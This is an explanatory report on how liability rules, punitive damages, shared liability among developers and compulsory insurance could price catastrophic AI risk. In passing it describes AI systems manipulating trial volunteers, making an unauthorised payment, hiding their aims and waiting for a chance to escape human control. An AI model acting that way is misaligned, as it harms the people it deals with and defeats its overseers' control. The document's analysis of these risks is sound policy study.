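For example, a company with $100 million faces a 50% chance of an accident that would do $100 million of harm, and can reduce the chance to 40% by spending $16 million. If it does nothing, it expects to lose $50 million. If it buys the precaution, it has only $84 million left to lose, so its expected cost is $16 million plus 40% of $84 million, or $49.6 million. The company therefore buys the precaution, even though it costs $16 million and prevents only $10 million of expected harm to society.

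This discount grows with the likelihood of an accident. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) shows that if the chance of an accident is p, an extra dollar of care costs such a company only 1 − p dollars. It also finds that very poor companies still take too little care, and that companies overspend only within a range of wealth above that level.

The discount almost disappears for rare disasters. If the precaution in the example reduced the chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.4%, it would be worth $100,000 to society, and the company would pay at most about $100,400 for it. In the $2,000bn example, the company with $200bn would add only about $1.5 million to its $693 million budget for care.

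Beard's effect also depends on what the precaution does. In *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (2004), Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that companies overspend only on precautions that make accidents less likely. A company gains nothing by making an accident less severe if the accident would still bankrupt it. Their example is an injurer with assets of 100 and a 10% chance of an accident. If less care raises the harm from 120 to 240, the expected liability stays at 10, because the injurer loses all of its assets either way. If less care instead doubles the chance of an accident, the expected liability doubles to 20.

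This affects whether a company buys emergency systems. Suppose that a company with $100bn faces a 1% annual chance of the $2,000bn accident, and that a shutdown system costing $1bn a year would limit the harm to $50bn. The system would reduce the expected harm to society by $19.5bn a year. But the company's own expected loss would rise from $1bn a year to $1.5bn, made up of $1bn for the system and $0.5bn in expected damages. It would therefore not buy the system, even though it could pay for the smaller accident in full. Under Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest's formula, only a company with at least $150bn would buy it.

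They add that a company may shift its spending from one kind of precaution to the other. A shipping company might buy more radar than society would want and no lifeboats, because radar reduces the company's chance of losing everything, while lifeboats reduce only other people's losses.

### Executives' own careers and lives

Executives could lose their jobs and reputations in a disaster, and a large enough one could kill them and their families. But they usually hold their positions for only a few years. If the annual chance of a disaster is 0.5%, an executive who stays for five years has a 97.5% chance of leaving before one happens. Trout cites the sociologist John Downer, who argues that short tenures and quarterly earnings reports make it hard to hold managers responsible for preventing very rare accidents.

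The danger to an executive's own life is also a tiny part of the danger to everyone. Suppose an accident would kill 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people. An executive who accepts a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of it runs a personal risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year, which the rewards of success could easily outweigh. The same decision would cause, on average, 80,000 deaths a year among everyone else.

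Fear for their own lives has not kept executives out of the race to build more capable AI, though it should restrain them most when the risk is human extinction, which they could not escape. Trout cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. A leader who expects a less careful rival to build the same technology may see the danger as a reason to stay ahead.

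Good intentions may not be enough either, because developers can disagree about what is safe. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

### Shareholders who own the rest of the economy

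Many investors hold shares in hundreds of companies, so a disaster caused by one would damage the others they own. Suppose the same shareholders own both the company with $200bn and the companies that would suffer half of the $2,000bn harm. After the company had paid out its $200bn, the others would still bear $900bn of uncompensated harm, so the shareholders would lose $1,100bn in total. They would want the company to spend $2.4bn a year on care instead of $0.69bn, which would reduce the chance of disaster to about 0.09%.

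Even these shareholders would not count the other half of the harm, which consists of deaths and damage to homes and public property. Founders and early investors may have most of their wealth in a single company. Diversification also makes shareholders less worried about any one company failing. Easterbrook and Fischel count this as a benefit because managers can then pursue any venture that is profitable on average, even if it might bankrupt the company.

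Diversified owners would also have to know about the danger and be able to make managers act on it. Easterbrook and Fischel say such investors have neither the expertise nor the incentive to monitor managers. A shareholder who investigates a company's safety pays the whole cost but gets only a share of the benefit, in proportion to their holding. Unhappy shareholders usually sell instead, but selling would not protect diversified investors from this kind of accident, which would damage their other investments no matter who owned the company.

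## The view that the answer is to extend liability

If companies take too little care because their owners don't have to pay for all the damage, lawmakers could extend liability. In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman proposed ending limited liability for accidents while keeping it for ordinary debts. More recent proposals for AI would not make shareholders liable. One would make a developer pay for disasters that nearly happened, and another would make a developer's competitors pay any damages the developer could not.

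### Sending the bill to shareholders

Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, victims would first collect what they could from the company. Each shareholder would then owe a part of the shortfall proportional to their holding. If the harm exceeded the company's assets by $500 billion, an investor with 0.01% of the shares would owe $50 million, no matter how much the other shareholders could pay.

Partners in an ordinary partnership face joint and several liability, a harsher rule that lets victims demand the whole sum from any one partner. Hansmann and Kraakman compare the two rules using a hotel fire that does $200 million more damage than the hotel company can pay for. A rich investor owns 5% of the company, and two hoteliers with little money own the rest. Under joint and several liability, the investor could owe the full $200 million. Under the proportional rule, the investor owes $10 million,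 and the victims bear whatever the hoteliers cannot pay.

The proportional rule gives up that money to meet Easterbrook and Fischel's objections. If what each investor owes depends only on their own holding, shareholders don't need to check each other's wealth, and a share is worth as much to a rich buyer as to a poor one.

Lenders would keep their limited liability and would be paid before victims. If the earlier company, with $50bn of assets and $20bn of debt, caused $100bn of harm, its lenders would get their $20bn, and the victims would get $30bn from the company and up to $70bn from its shareholders.

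Shareholders would try to sell as soon as they heard of an accident. If liability fell on whoever held the shares when a court gave judgment, they could pass it to people with nothing to lose. If it fell on whoever held the shares when the harm occurred, a court dealing with a slow-acting hazard such as asbestos would have to trace ten or twenty years of owners. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable whoever owned the shares on the earliest of three dates: when the victims sue, when managers realise that claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor. People who bought shares after that date would owe nothing for the accident, so trading could resume.

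In the earlier $2,000bn example, the company has payable assets of $200bn, which leaves a shortfall of $1,800bn. The table shows how much care its owners would want if they expected victims to collect different shares of that shortfall.

| Part of the shortfall collected | Owners' total loss | Spending on care | Remaining annual chance | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200bn | $0.69bn | 0.5% | $10.7bn |
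| A tenth | $380bn | $1.3bn | 0.26% | $6.6bn |
| Half | $1,100bn | $2.4bn | 0.09% | $4.2bn |
| All | $2,000bn | $3.0bn | 0.05% | $4.0bn |

Courts would not have to find every shareholder, since collecting half of the shortfall would bring nearly all of the benefit.

Shareholders in large companies do not choose the precautions themselves. But Hansmann and Kraakman expect managers to take more care if shareholders are liable, because investors would pay less for shares that might leave them owing large damages. Even if managers ignored the share price, dangerous companies would find it harder to raise money, and there would be fewer of them.

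### Whether shareholders could pay

Hansmann and Kraakman thought even a catastrophic judgment was unlikely to exceed a public company's value by more than about five times. An investor with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would then lose $25,000, and a large institution with 0.2% of its assets in the company would lose 1% of its assets. They considered such losses serious but no worse than an ordinary fall in the market.

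Some shareholders might be unable to pay after larger accidents. If the company's shares were worth $200bn, the shortfall in the $2,000bn example would be nine times their value, and the small investor would owe $45,000 on top of the lost $5,000 stake. After a $10,000bn accident, the same investor would owe $245,000, more than the whole portfolio. The institution would owe 9.8% of its assets, and the accident would probably have damaged its other investments too. Founders would run out of money at much smaller losses. A founder with a tenth of the shares would owe $180bn after the $2,000bn accident.

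Some historical evidence suggests that investors will accept such a rule. California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings from 1849 until 1931, apparently without crippling its industry. By 1844, England had nearly 1,000 companies with unlimited liability, some with thousands of shareholders. But Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge that accident claims against shareholders were rare then, so this history is better evidence of whether people would invest than of whether companies would be careful.

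A sceptic could also ask whether the problem is common enough to justify extending liability, since accidents have bankrupted few large companies. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that counting bankruptcies understates the problem. If a company worth $3bn does $10bn of harm, the victims may settle for $2.5bn because they could never collect more than $3bn, and the company survives. They also point to asbestos, which had bankrupted eleven major companies since 1982. One of them, Johns-Manville, put $1.7bn into a trust for its victims. The trust ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the remaining claims were worth an estimated $6bn.

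### Whether the shares would move out of reach

Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, objected that financial markets would defeat the rule. Investors beyond the reach of American courts would buy the shares of dangerous companies, and everyone else would hold shares of safe companies. Both groups could use further trades to restore roughly the mix of risk and return they had before, and victims would have nobody to collect from.

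Hansmann and Kraakman cite a 1990 newspaper report of a similar attempt. A Texas oil trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, for at least 20 cents a barrel, so that he would be liable for a spill instead of the refiners. He planned to sell his American property and move his family to Switzerland.

*Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* (1992), a reply to Grundfest, examines how investors might avoid liability. A company could raise most of its money from securities that resemble shares but carry no liability, such as bonds that convert into shares. The paper answers that this would only concentrate the liability on the remaining shareholders. Replacing 90% of a large company's shares might save it nothing if thousands of people who could pay still held the rest. The company would have to keep only a tiny amount of ordinary shares and place them with people who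 had no assets, and a court could recognise this and treat the bonds as shares. If a bank set up a fund to hold one dangerous company's shares and shield the investors behind it, a court could divide the fund's bill among those investors.

Small American shareholders might avoid paying because each would owe too little to be worth pursuing. Hansmann and Kraakman propose that Congress send all claims from a disaster to one court and add collection costs to the bills of shareholders who refuse to pay.

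They found foreign shareholders the hardest case, because other countries might refuse to enforce the bills. They suggested requiring companies in dangerous industries to have at least 60% of their shares held by investors whom American courts could reach. A company could avoid this by buying a very large amount of liability insurance. They chose 60% arbitrarily and admitted that the rule would need more detail to stop foreign owners from investing through American funds.

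In the $2,000bn example, a 60% rule would work fairly well. If the other 40% of shareholders paid nothing towards the shortfall, the owners as a group would still have $1,280bn at stake and would want to spend $2.5bn a year on care. But a shareholder within reach of the courts would want to spend $3.0bn, and one out of reach would want to spend $0.69bn, so the amount spent would depend largely on which of them controlled the company.

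Grundfest's objection therefore does not defeat the proposal, but it shows how much supporting regulation the proposal needs. Hansmann and Kraakman left open whether the benefits would justify the costs.

### Sending the bill to whoever is in control

In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) calls limited liability for accidents "one of mankind's dumbest mistakes" and lists AI among the technologies that could make it more costly. But making every shareholder of a large company pay might take hundreds of thousands of lawsuits. In 2002, the legal scholar Nina Mendelson proposed unlimited liability for controlling shareholders only. LoPucki would extend this to people who control a company without owning shares, and would bar controllers from doing business in the United States unless they accepted the authority of its courts.

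According to an abstract of the article, victims could usually enforce this rule in a single lawsuit, and whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act would be liable. A controller could not escape liability by selling the company before the harm appeared.

The rule could have a strong effect on care even if it raised little money. Suppose the controller of the company with $200bn owns a tenth of it and has another $80bn elsewhere. After the $2,000bn accident, the victims would collect only $80bn more than under limited liability. But the controller would lose $100bn in the accident and would bear only a tenth of the company's spending on care, and so would want it to spend $2.3bn a year, up from $0.69bn under limited liability.

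A controller with only $1bn elsewhere would want to spend about $0.74bn, hardly more than before. Hansmann and Kraakman had a similar worry about making directors and senior managers pay. If the possible damages far exceeded a manager's means, someone might take the job for a very high salary and risk personal bankruptcy. They also doubted that courts could define control in a workable way. A parent company with 49% of the shares can run a business if the other 51% belong to thousands of small investors, and any fixed threshold would encourage owners to stay just below it.

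### Damages for near misses

Shareholders or controllers would have to pay after the disaster, when they may be unable to and the courts may have stopped working. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants companies to pay earlier. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, his main paper on the subject, proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to victims. They would apply when an AI system caused harm that its developer could pay for, but the incident showed that the system could have caused a catastrophe.

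In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Nobody wanted the system to behave this way, which suggests that its developer does not fully control its goals. A more capable system with the same flaw might have behaved well until it had a chance to break free of human control. The court would award the patients compensation and also make the company pay for having run that larger risk.

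In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil uses a formula that separates two quantities. CT is the total compensation expected for accidents the company can pay for, and N reflects the risk that is too large to compensate. If a company reduces N, it can expect to pay less in punitive damages even if CT stays the same. Reducing only CT does not help it, unless it eliminates compensable harm altogether. The simplest rule with these properties is

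punitive damages in a case = N × C / CT,

where C is the compensation due in that case.

Suppose, for example, that a system has a 0.01% annual chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, so N is $1bn a year. It also has a 2% annual chance of a near miss that does $5 million of harm, so CT is $100,000 a year. C is 50 times CT, so each near miss carries punitive damages of 50 times N, or $50bn. The company should expect to pay 2% of that, or $1bn a year, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. If the company only halved the harm done in each near miss, C and CT would both halve and the punitive damages would still be $50bn.

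A company with $100bn could pay such a bill, though a second one would bankrupt it. A company with $10bn could not, and would face only a fifth of the expected harm. The size of each bill depends on the ratio of near misses to catastrophes, which is 200 to one in this example. Weil says that with 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that with only ten they would probably fail for the most extreme risks. The table applies the same reasoning to the $10 trillion loss.

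| Near misses per catastrophe | Annual chance of a near miss | Damages needed in each | What a company with $100bn expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | $10bn | $1bn a year |
| 200 | 2% | $50bn | $1bn a year |
| 10 | 0.1% | $1,000bn | $0.1bn a year |
| 1 | 0.01% | $10,000bn | $0.01bn a year |

Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and a court would have to estimate it along with the chance and size of the catastrophe. If a jury put the annual chance at 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the $50bn award would fall to $5bn. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that such awards would be too noisy a signal to make companies more careful, and that a government scheme that charges developers according to their risk would be better. Weil wants safety researchers to develop better estimation methods before courts need them.

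The awards might also be unconstitutional. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. A $50 billion award for $5 million of harm would be 10,000 times the compensation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* includes this among its objections and argues that the proposal would require a major change throughout accident law.

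A company might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. For example, it could train a system not to deceive people in the ways that lead to lawsuits, without changing the system's underlying aims. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a discussion of the proposal, reports that Weil agrees this is a danger. He answers that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. An accident would lead to large damages only if measures that prevent similar accidents would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Courts would then need to know still more about how AI systems fail.

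Some catastrophes may happen without a near miss first. A system that understands its situation well enough to wait for an opportunity would cause few smaller accidents beforehand, so the most dangerous systems could produce the fewest cases for a court to punish. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that his mechanism would not work for such risks. If they turned out to be likely, he thinks governments might have to approve AI models before release, much as they approve drugs.

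Even where the mechanism works, it does not set money aside for the victims of a later catastrophe. Punitive damages normally go to the people who sued, so a $50bn award would leave the company with less to pay anyone it harmed afterwards.

### Making competitors pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one frontier developer causes more harm than it can pay for, the others should have to cover the rest. He takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the customers of an insurer that has failed.

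Each company's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue, like the one that sets American banks' deposit insurance payments. Suppose developer A has $200bn and causes a $600bn accident, leaving a shortfall of $400bn. If the formula gives developers B, C and D risk scores of 50, 30 and 20, they pay $200bn, $120bn and $80bn. If D had cut its score to 10, it would have paid about $44bn, and B and C would have paid the difference.

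This gives D a reason to become safer only if the score measures safety. Computing power and revenue mostly measure size, so a careful developer and a reckless one of the same size could get the same score. The cheapest way to lower the score might be to train smaller models. Friedman warns that regulations based on model size go out of date when new designs achieve dangerous abilities at smaller scales, and the same could happen to his formula.

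Developers would also have a reason to watch each other. If A has a 0.5% annual chance of causing the $600bn accident, B's expected share is $1bn a year, so B would gain by spending less than that to remove the danger. Friedman expects companies to agree on safety practices, hire outside auditors and share tools for controlling AI systems. A developer that invents such a tool today bears the whole cost while its rivals can copy it, but under his scheme it would benefit from their copying. The companies might also form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have, and charge riskier members more.

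At best, the developers would behave like one company with all of their assets. Five developers with $200bn each would then have $1,000bn at stake. In the $2,000bn example, that would raise spending on care at the company running the risk from $0.69bn to $2.3bn a year and reduce the chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%. But the largest disasters cost far more than $1,000bn. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16,000bn, sixteen times what these five companies could pay.

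How close the companies came to this best case would depend on how well they could monitor each other. Friedman's preferred way to stop companies from relying on their rivals' money is to make the company that caused the accident pay everything it has first. That company would have exactly as much to lose as before, so in the example it would still choose to spend only $0.69bn. Any improvement would have to come from pressure by its rivals. They would need to see its unreleased models and safety tests, which are among its most valuable secrets, and have some way to make it change course.

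Companies that can inspect and restrain each other can also collude. An agreement to delay dangerous models might look much like an agreement to delay competition, and established developers could write safety standards that newcomers cannot afford to meet. Friedman thinks honest cooperation on safety would probably be legal under American competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. A broad exemption would make monitoring easier but collusion harder to prosecute. A newcomer with few assets could leave the other companies with a very large bill, so they would have legitimate reasons to keep it out, as well as the desire to limit competition.

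Careful companies would pay for careless ones, and a large enough accident could bankrupt them all. Friedman replies that the public bears these losses today, and that other developers are better placed than the public to prevent them. The more reckless a company seems, the more reason its rivals have to press it to stop. He also considers having rivals start paying before the company at fault is insolvent, since its collapse might interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its technology. The company could then repay its rivals over time, as it would a loan.

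### American law and the bills before Congress

Extra liability matters only if a court would hold the developer responsible. Weil says negligence is the only route clearly open to victims under current American law. They must prove that the developer failed to take an established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Courts consider whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk, and Weil expects them to treat AI the same way. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that people could get around the safeguards. Weil would apply strict liability to AI instead, as the law already does to people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

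When an AI system acts on its own over many steps, victims also have to show who was at fault. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He had not authorised the payment, and the developer could not have predicted it. A California law, AB 316, prevents defendants from escaping liability merely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Another California law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Neither law settles how courts should divide the blame between user and developer.

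In September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models that people misuse. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal penalties could affect executives even when their company has no more money to lose. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that such penalties may be necessary for serious offences that are hard to detect, but consider them too costly to replace ordinary liability.

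Earlier bills in Congress differ on whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers for defective products under federal law. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil suits over some errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish technical information about those systems.

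## The view that compulsory insurance can price losses beyond insolvency

Under extended liability, a company pays after something has gone wrong, whereas an insurer charges it a premium every year. If the law made companies buy cover for harm they could not pay for themselves, they would bear some of the cost of a disaster before it happened, and victims could collect from the insurer.

### Turning a rare loss into a yearly bill

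The pure premium is the expected annual loss under a policy, before the insurer adds its own costs and the cost of its capital. In the $2,000bn example, suppose the company with $200bn must insure the $1,800bn it could not pay. If it spends $0.69bn a year on care, as it would without insurance, the annual chance of disaster is 0.5% and the pure premium is $9bn. If it spends $3.0bn, the chance falls to 0.05% and the premium to $0.9bn. Spending another $2.3bn on care would save it $8.1bn in premiums, so it chooses the amount of care that is best for society.

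Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is and adjusts the premium to match. Otherwise insurance creates moral hazard, a weaker incentive to take care because someone else bears the loss. In the last two of the table's four cases, the insurer correctly guesses how little care the company will take and charges for it.

| Policy | Spending on care | Remaining annual chance | Premium | Company's total yearly cost |
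|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.69bn | 0.5% | none | $1.7bn |
| Harm above $200bn, price depends on care | $3.0bn | 0.05% | $0.9bn | $4.0bn |
| Harm above $200bn, price ignores care | $0.69bn | 0.5% | $9bn | $10.7bn |
| All harm, price ignores care | $0 | 1% | $20bn | $20bn |

All three policies would pay the victims in full, but the last would make the disaster twice as likely as it would be without insurance.

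The first two rows also show why a company would not buy this insurance voluntarily. Even the best policy adds $2.3bn a year to its costs, and the benefit goes to the people the company might harm. Trout therefore thinks the law has to require insurance, and a study of Texas oil wells lends some support to insurance requirements. The law could instead make companies hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout reports that economic theory is divided between the two. Asset requirements may work better when companies mainly control how likely an accident is, and insurance may work better when they mainly control how bad it is.

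AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory insurance by pointing to car insurance, which nearly every American state requires. Insurers have to pay for crashes, so they fund an institute that rates car safety, and they want its ratings to be accurate. But a single enormous policy is much harder to provide than car insurance. Car crashes are frequent and mostly unrelated, so an insurer with millions of drivers can predict its yearly claims closely and needs little money in reserve beyond its premiums.

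### The cost of holding $100bn

Suppose a company has $100bn of its own and must insure the next $100bn of harm. On the first worked curve (0.1/x), the pure premium is the area between $100bn and $200bn:

0.1 × ln(200/100) = $0.069bn, or about $69m a year.

The insurer must be able to pay $100bn in any year, including the first. If it holds the whole sum in reserve, and its investors want 5% a year on top of what the reserve earns, the capital costs $5bn a year. The policy then costs about 73 times the expected loss. On the heavy-tailed curve, the expected loss would be about $0.83bn, still much less than the cost of the capital.

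Insurers normally need far less capital than this. Trout estimates that American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion and have promised to pay up to a total of $30–45 trillion under their policies. At that ratio, $100bn of cover would need about $2.4bn to $3.7bn of capital, which would cost between $120m and $180m a year. Insurers can hold so little because they never expect all of their policies to pay out together, but they could not rely on this with a handful of AI developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply more than 80% of the AI models that businesses use, so one defect could lead to claims from many customers at once.

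Despite the cost of capital, the company would still save money by taking more care. Halving its risk would cut its premium by about $35m a year, equal to the expected harm prevented in this layer. But full private cover on this scale would act more like a heavy tax on development than a price on risk, because the company would still owe more than $5bn and might give up a venture whose benefits were much greater than its expected harm.

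Private insurers are unlikely to offer anything close to it. Trout concludes from conversations with them that a few might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the maximum payout. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5%. He doesn't expect insurers to sell much more than $500m of cover. For a company with $100bn, even the $20bn that he considers the limit of commercial insurance would cover only about 4% of the expected losses beyond insolvency on the first worked curve, or $18m of $460m a year.

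Insurers can also raise money from investors through catastrophe bonds. The investors put money into a trust and receive high interest. If a specified disaster occurs, some or all of the money pays claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond matures. Victims can rely on the money even if the insurer fails. But the trust must hold the full amount from the start, as in the $5bn calculation, and Trout and colleagues report that these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

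Some people hope that the price of such a bond would show how dangerous investors think a developer is. Trout and colleagues doubt that we would learn much from the price, because developers know far more about the risk than investors do. Someone would still have to pay for a careful assessment before anyone could issue the bond.

### Insurers' retreat from AI in 2026

In 2026 many insurers were trying to reduce their exposure to AI. Older policies often neither mention nor exclude AI, so insurers may owe money for accidents they never priced. In January, insurers became able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard clauses from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for American insurers. Trout and colleagues report that WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and that regulators had approved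 more than 80% of the forms insurers submitted.

AI Central's *The coverage gap* quotes a very broad exclusion proposed by WR Berkley, which covers claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including claims about products that merely contain it. Insurers do not always intend to use an exclusion as soon as they file it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it wanted flexibility for the future and had no immediate plans to apply its own.

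A few insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI. These cover losses from problems such as invented answers, leaked data and copyright violations, and pay up to $50m, one two-thousandth of the $100bn layer. Trout and colleagues think businesses that use AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers share accident data and agree on standards. For now, they advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying models from these policies, because one failure could affect so many customers. They expect developers to need special institutions for the largest disasters.

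*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to strengthen the insurance market. Allen's main concern is that businesses without insurance will be slower to adopt AI, a problem the market could solve without covering any catastrophes.

### When insurers make their customers more careful

Compulsory insurance prevents disasters only if it makes companies more careful. Trout (2025) proposes a two-step test of whether it will. The first step is to identify what, if anything, is distorting companies' decisions, such as a shortage of assets, competition, overconfidence or the hope of a government rescue. If nothing is, insurance cannot make companies more careful and may make them less so through moral hazard. The second step is to ask whether insurers in that market have the means and the motive to correct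 the distortion.

Trout blames competition for carelessness in frontier AI. Insurers could help with this because they don't have to choose between spending money on safety and on a more capable product. Whether they would help depends on the kind of policy. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to customers whose policies could cost the insurer over $100m. Similarly, in studies of pollution insurance that he cites, cover for catastrophes such as oil spills seems to make companies more careful, while cover for frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made them less careful.

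The liability rule also affects insurers' incentives. If courts ask only whether a company met its industry's standards, an insurer that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping those standards low. Trout therefore thinks compulsory insurance works best with strict liability. He expects insurers to do poorly with harm that takes decades to appear, as asbestos diseases did, because a careless customer may no longer exist when the claims arrive.

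The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical of insurers as regulators. According to Trout, they point out that an insurer may spend money to make its customers safer and then lose them to a competitor, which can charge less because the risk has fallen. Some insurers also set prices too low to win business, or help their customers avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. But Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers who specialise in one industry can be quite effective.

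In a 2025 paper, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff used lessons from cyber insurance to argue that AI insurers would find it very hard to tell careful companies from careless ones, and would base their prices on simple facts such as size and industry. At a panel described by techUK (2026), Lukasz Szpruch similarly argued that cyber insurers relied on superficial surveys because security is difficult to assess, and that customers often chose whichever insurer scrutinized them least. After a breach, insurers often sent lawyers before technical staff. The threat of lawsuits also discouraged companies from sharing information that could have helped others.

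Trout replies that cyber insurers have usually priced their total risk well. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $60m and $3bn respectively, yet claims that year were only about 32% of premiums. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the pandemic. This record shows that insurers can stay profitable, helped by policies that exclude many catastrophes, but it is much weaker evidence that they made their customers safer.

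Insurers don't always need precise prices to improve safety. Many cyber insurers refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an AI system reads. He also argues that even a rough price would discourage developers from releasing too many products too quickly. That may be true, but such a price would not reward a developer for making each product safer, as the third row of the earlier table shows.

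Nuclear insurance has a better record. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium according to the results. But its job was easier than an AI insurer's would be. Reddy, in an essay on AI liability, notes that reactor designs were fairly stable, that physics limited the ways they could fail, and that insurers could learn from earlier incidents. Trout and colleagues expect AI loss data to go out of date quickly, because the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months.

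Insurers do worst with dangers they have not thought of. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers had not, and they lost heavily. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests making insurers estimate the cost of imagined AI disasters. The American government has required the same exercise for terrorist attacks for years. The exercise could stop insurers from overlooking a whole category of risk, though it would not produce reliable probabilities.

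### A narrow requirement and a mutual insurer

Trout warns that a badly designed requirement would achieve very little. Suppose every business developing or using AI had to carry $100m of cover, and insurers could choose what to exclude. Insurers would almost certainly exclude catastrophes. The largest companies would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive's losses fall on its parent, so it would not add an independent check on safety.

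He would instead require insurance only from the few frontier developers, and only for specified catastrophes. Each developer would need a policy worth about $2bn or more, which could not exclude events such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a strong credit rating and could not be a captive.

Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to sell such policies, which would push developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers didn't, the government could make insurers create a joint pool and charge higher prices. He says American Nuclear Insurers began in a similar way.

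A mutual would return any surplus to its members, so they would gain if it prevented accidents cheaply. It could borrow engineers from the developers and would understand their technology better than an outside insurer. If it were the only insurer that met the legal requirements, developers could not leave it for a less demanding one. That would solve the competition problem Abraham and Schwarcz identified, though the members might still agree to keep standards low.

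Trout, Kvist and Dattani developed the idea in September in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). They argue that courts are too slow and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. In a mutual, developers would enforce common standards, review each other's incidents and pay jointly for safety research. A week earlier, OpenAI had said it was working on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the companies were considering one modelled on the organisation that oversees American brokers. Unlike a standards body, a mutual has to pay when its standards fail.

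All three authors work for an AI insurance company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), so they have an interest in the proposal. Rune Kvist is its chief executive and co-founded it with Rajiv Dattani, according to the author notes in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, another article by the three. Trout is a research fellow there. He completed the research for his *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) before joining, and AIUC did not fund it, according to a note in the paper. His estimates of what insurers would sell, and at what price, still rest partly on private conversations that other researchers cannot check.

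The cover would also be too small to pay for a major disaster. On the first worked curve, if a company with $10bn bought another $2bn of cover, the policy would pay for about $18m of its $690m in expected annual losses beyond insolvency, or less than 3%. Nearly all of the benefit would have to come from inspections and safety conditions. Trout can accept this because he regards competition, not a shortage of assets, as the industry's main problem, but the policy would do little to address the concerns of someone mainly worried about unpaid harm.

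A mutual could offer larger policies, but it would have only a few members to share the risk. A disaster that damaged the whole industry's reputation could also leave the other members less able to pay just when the mutual needed their money.

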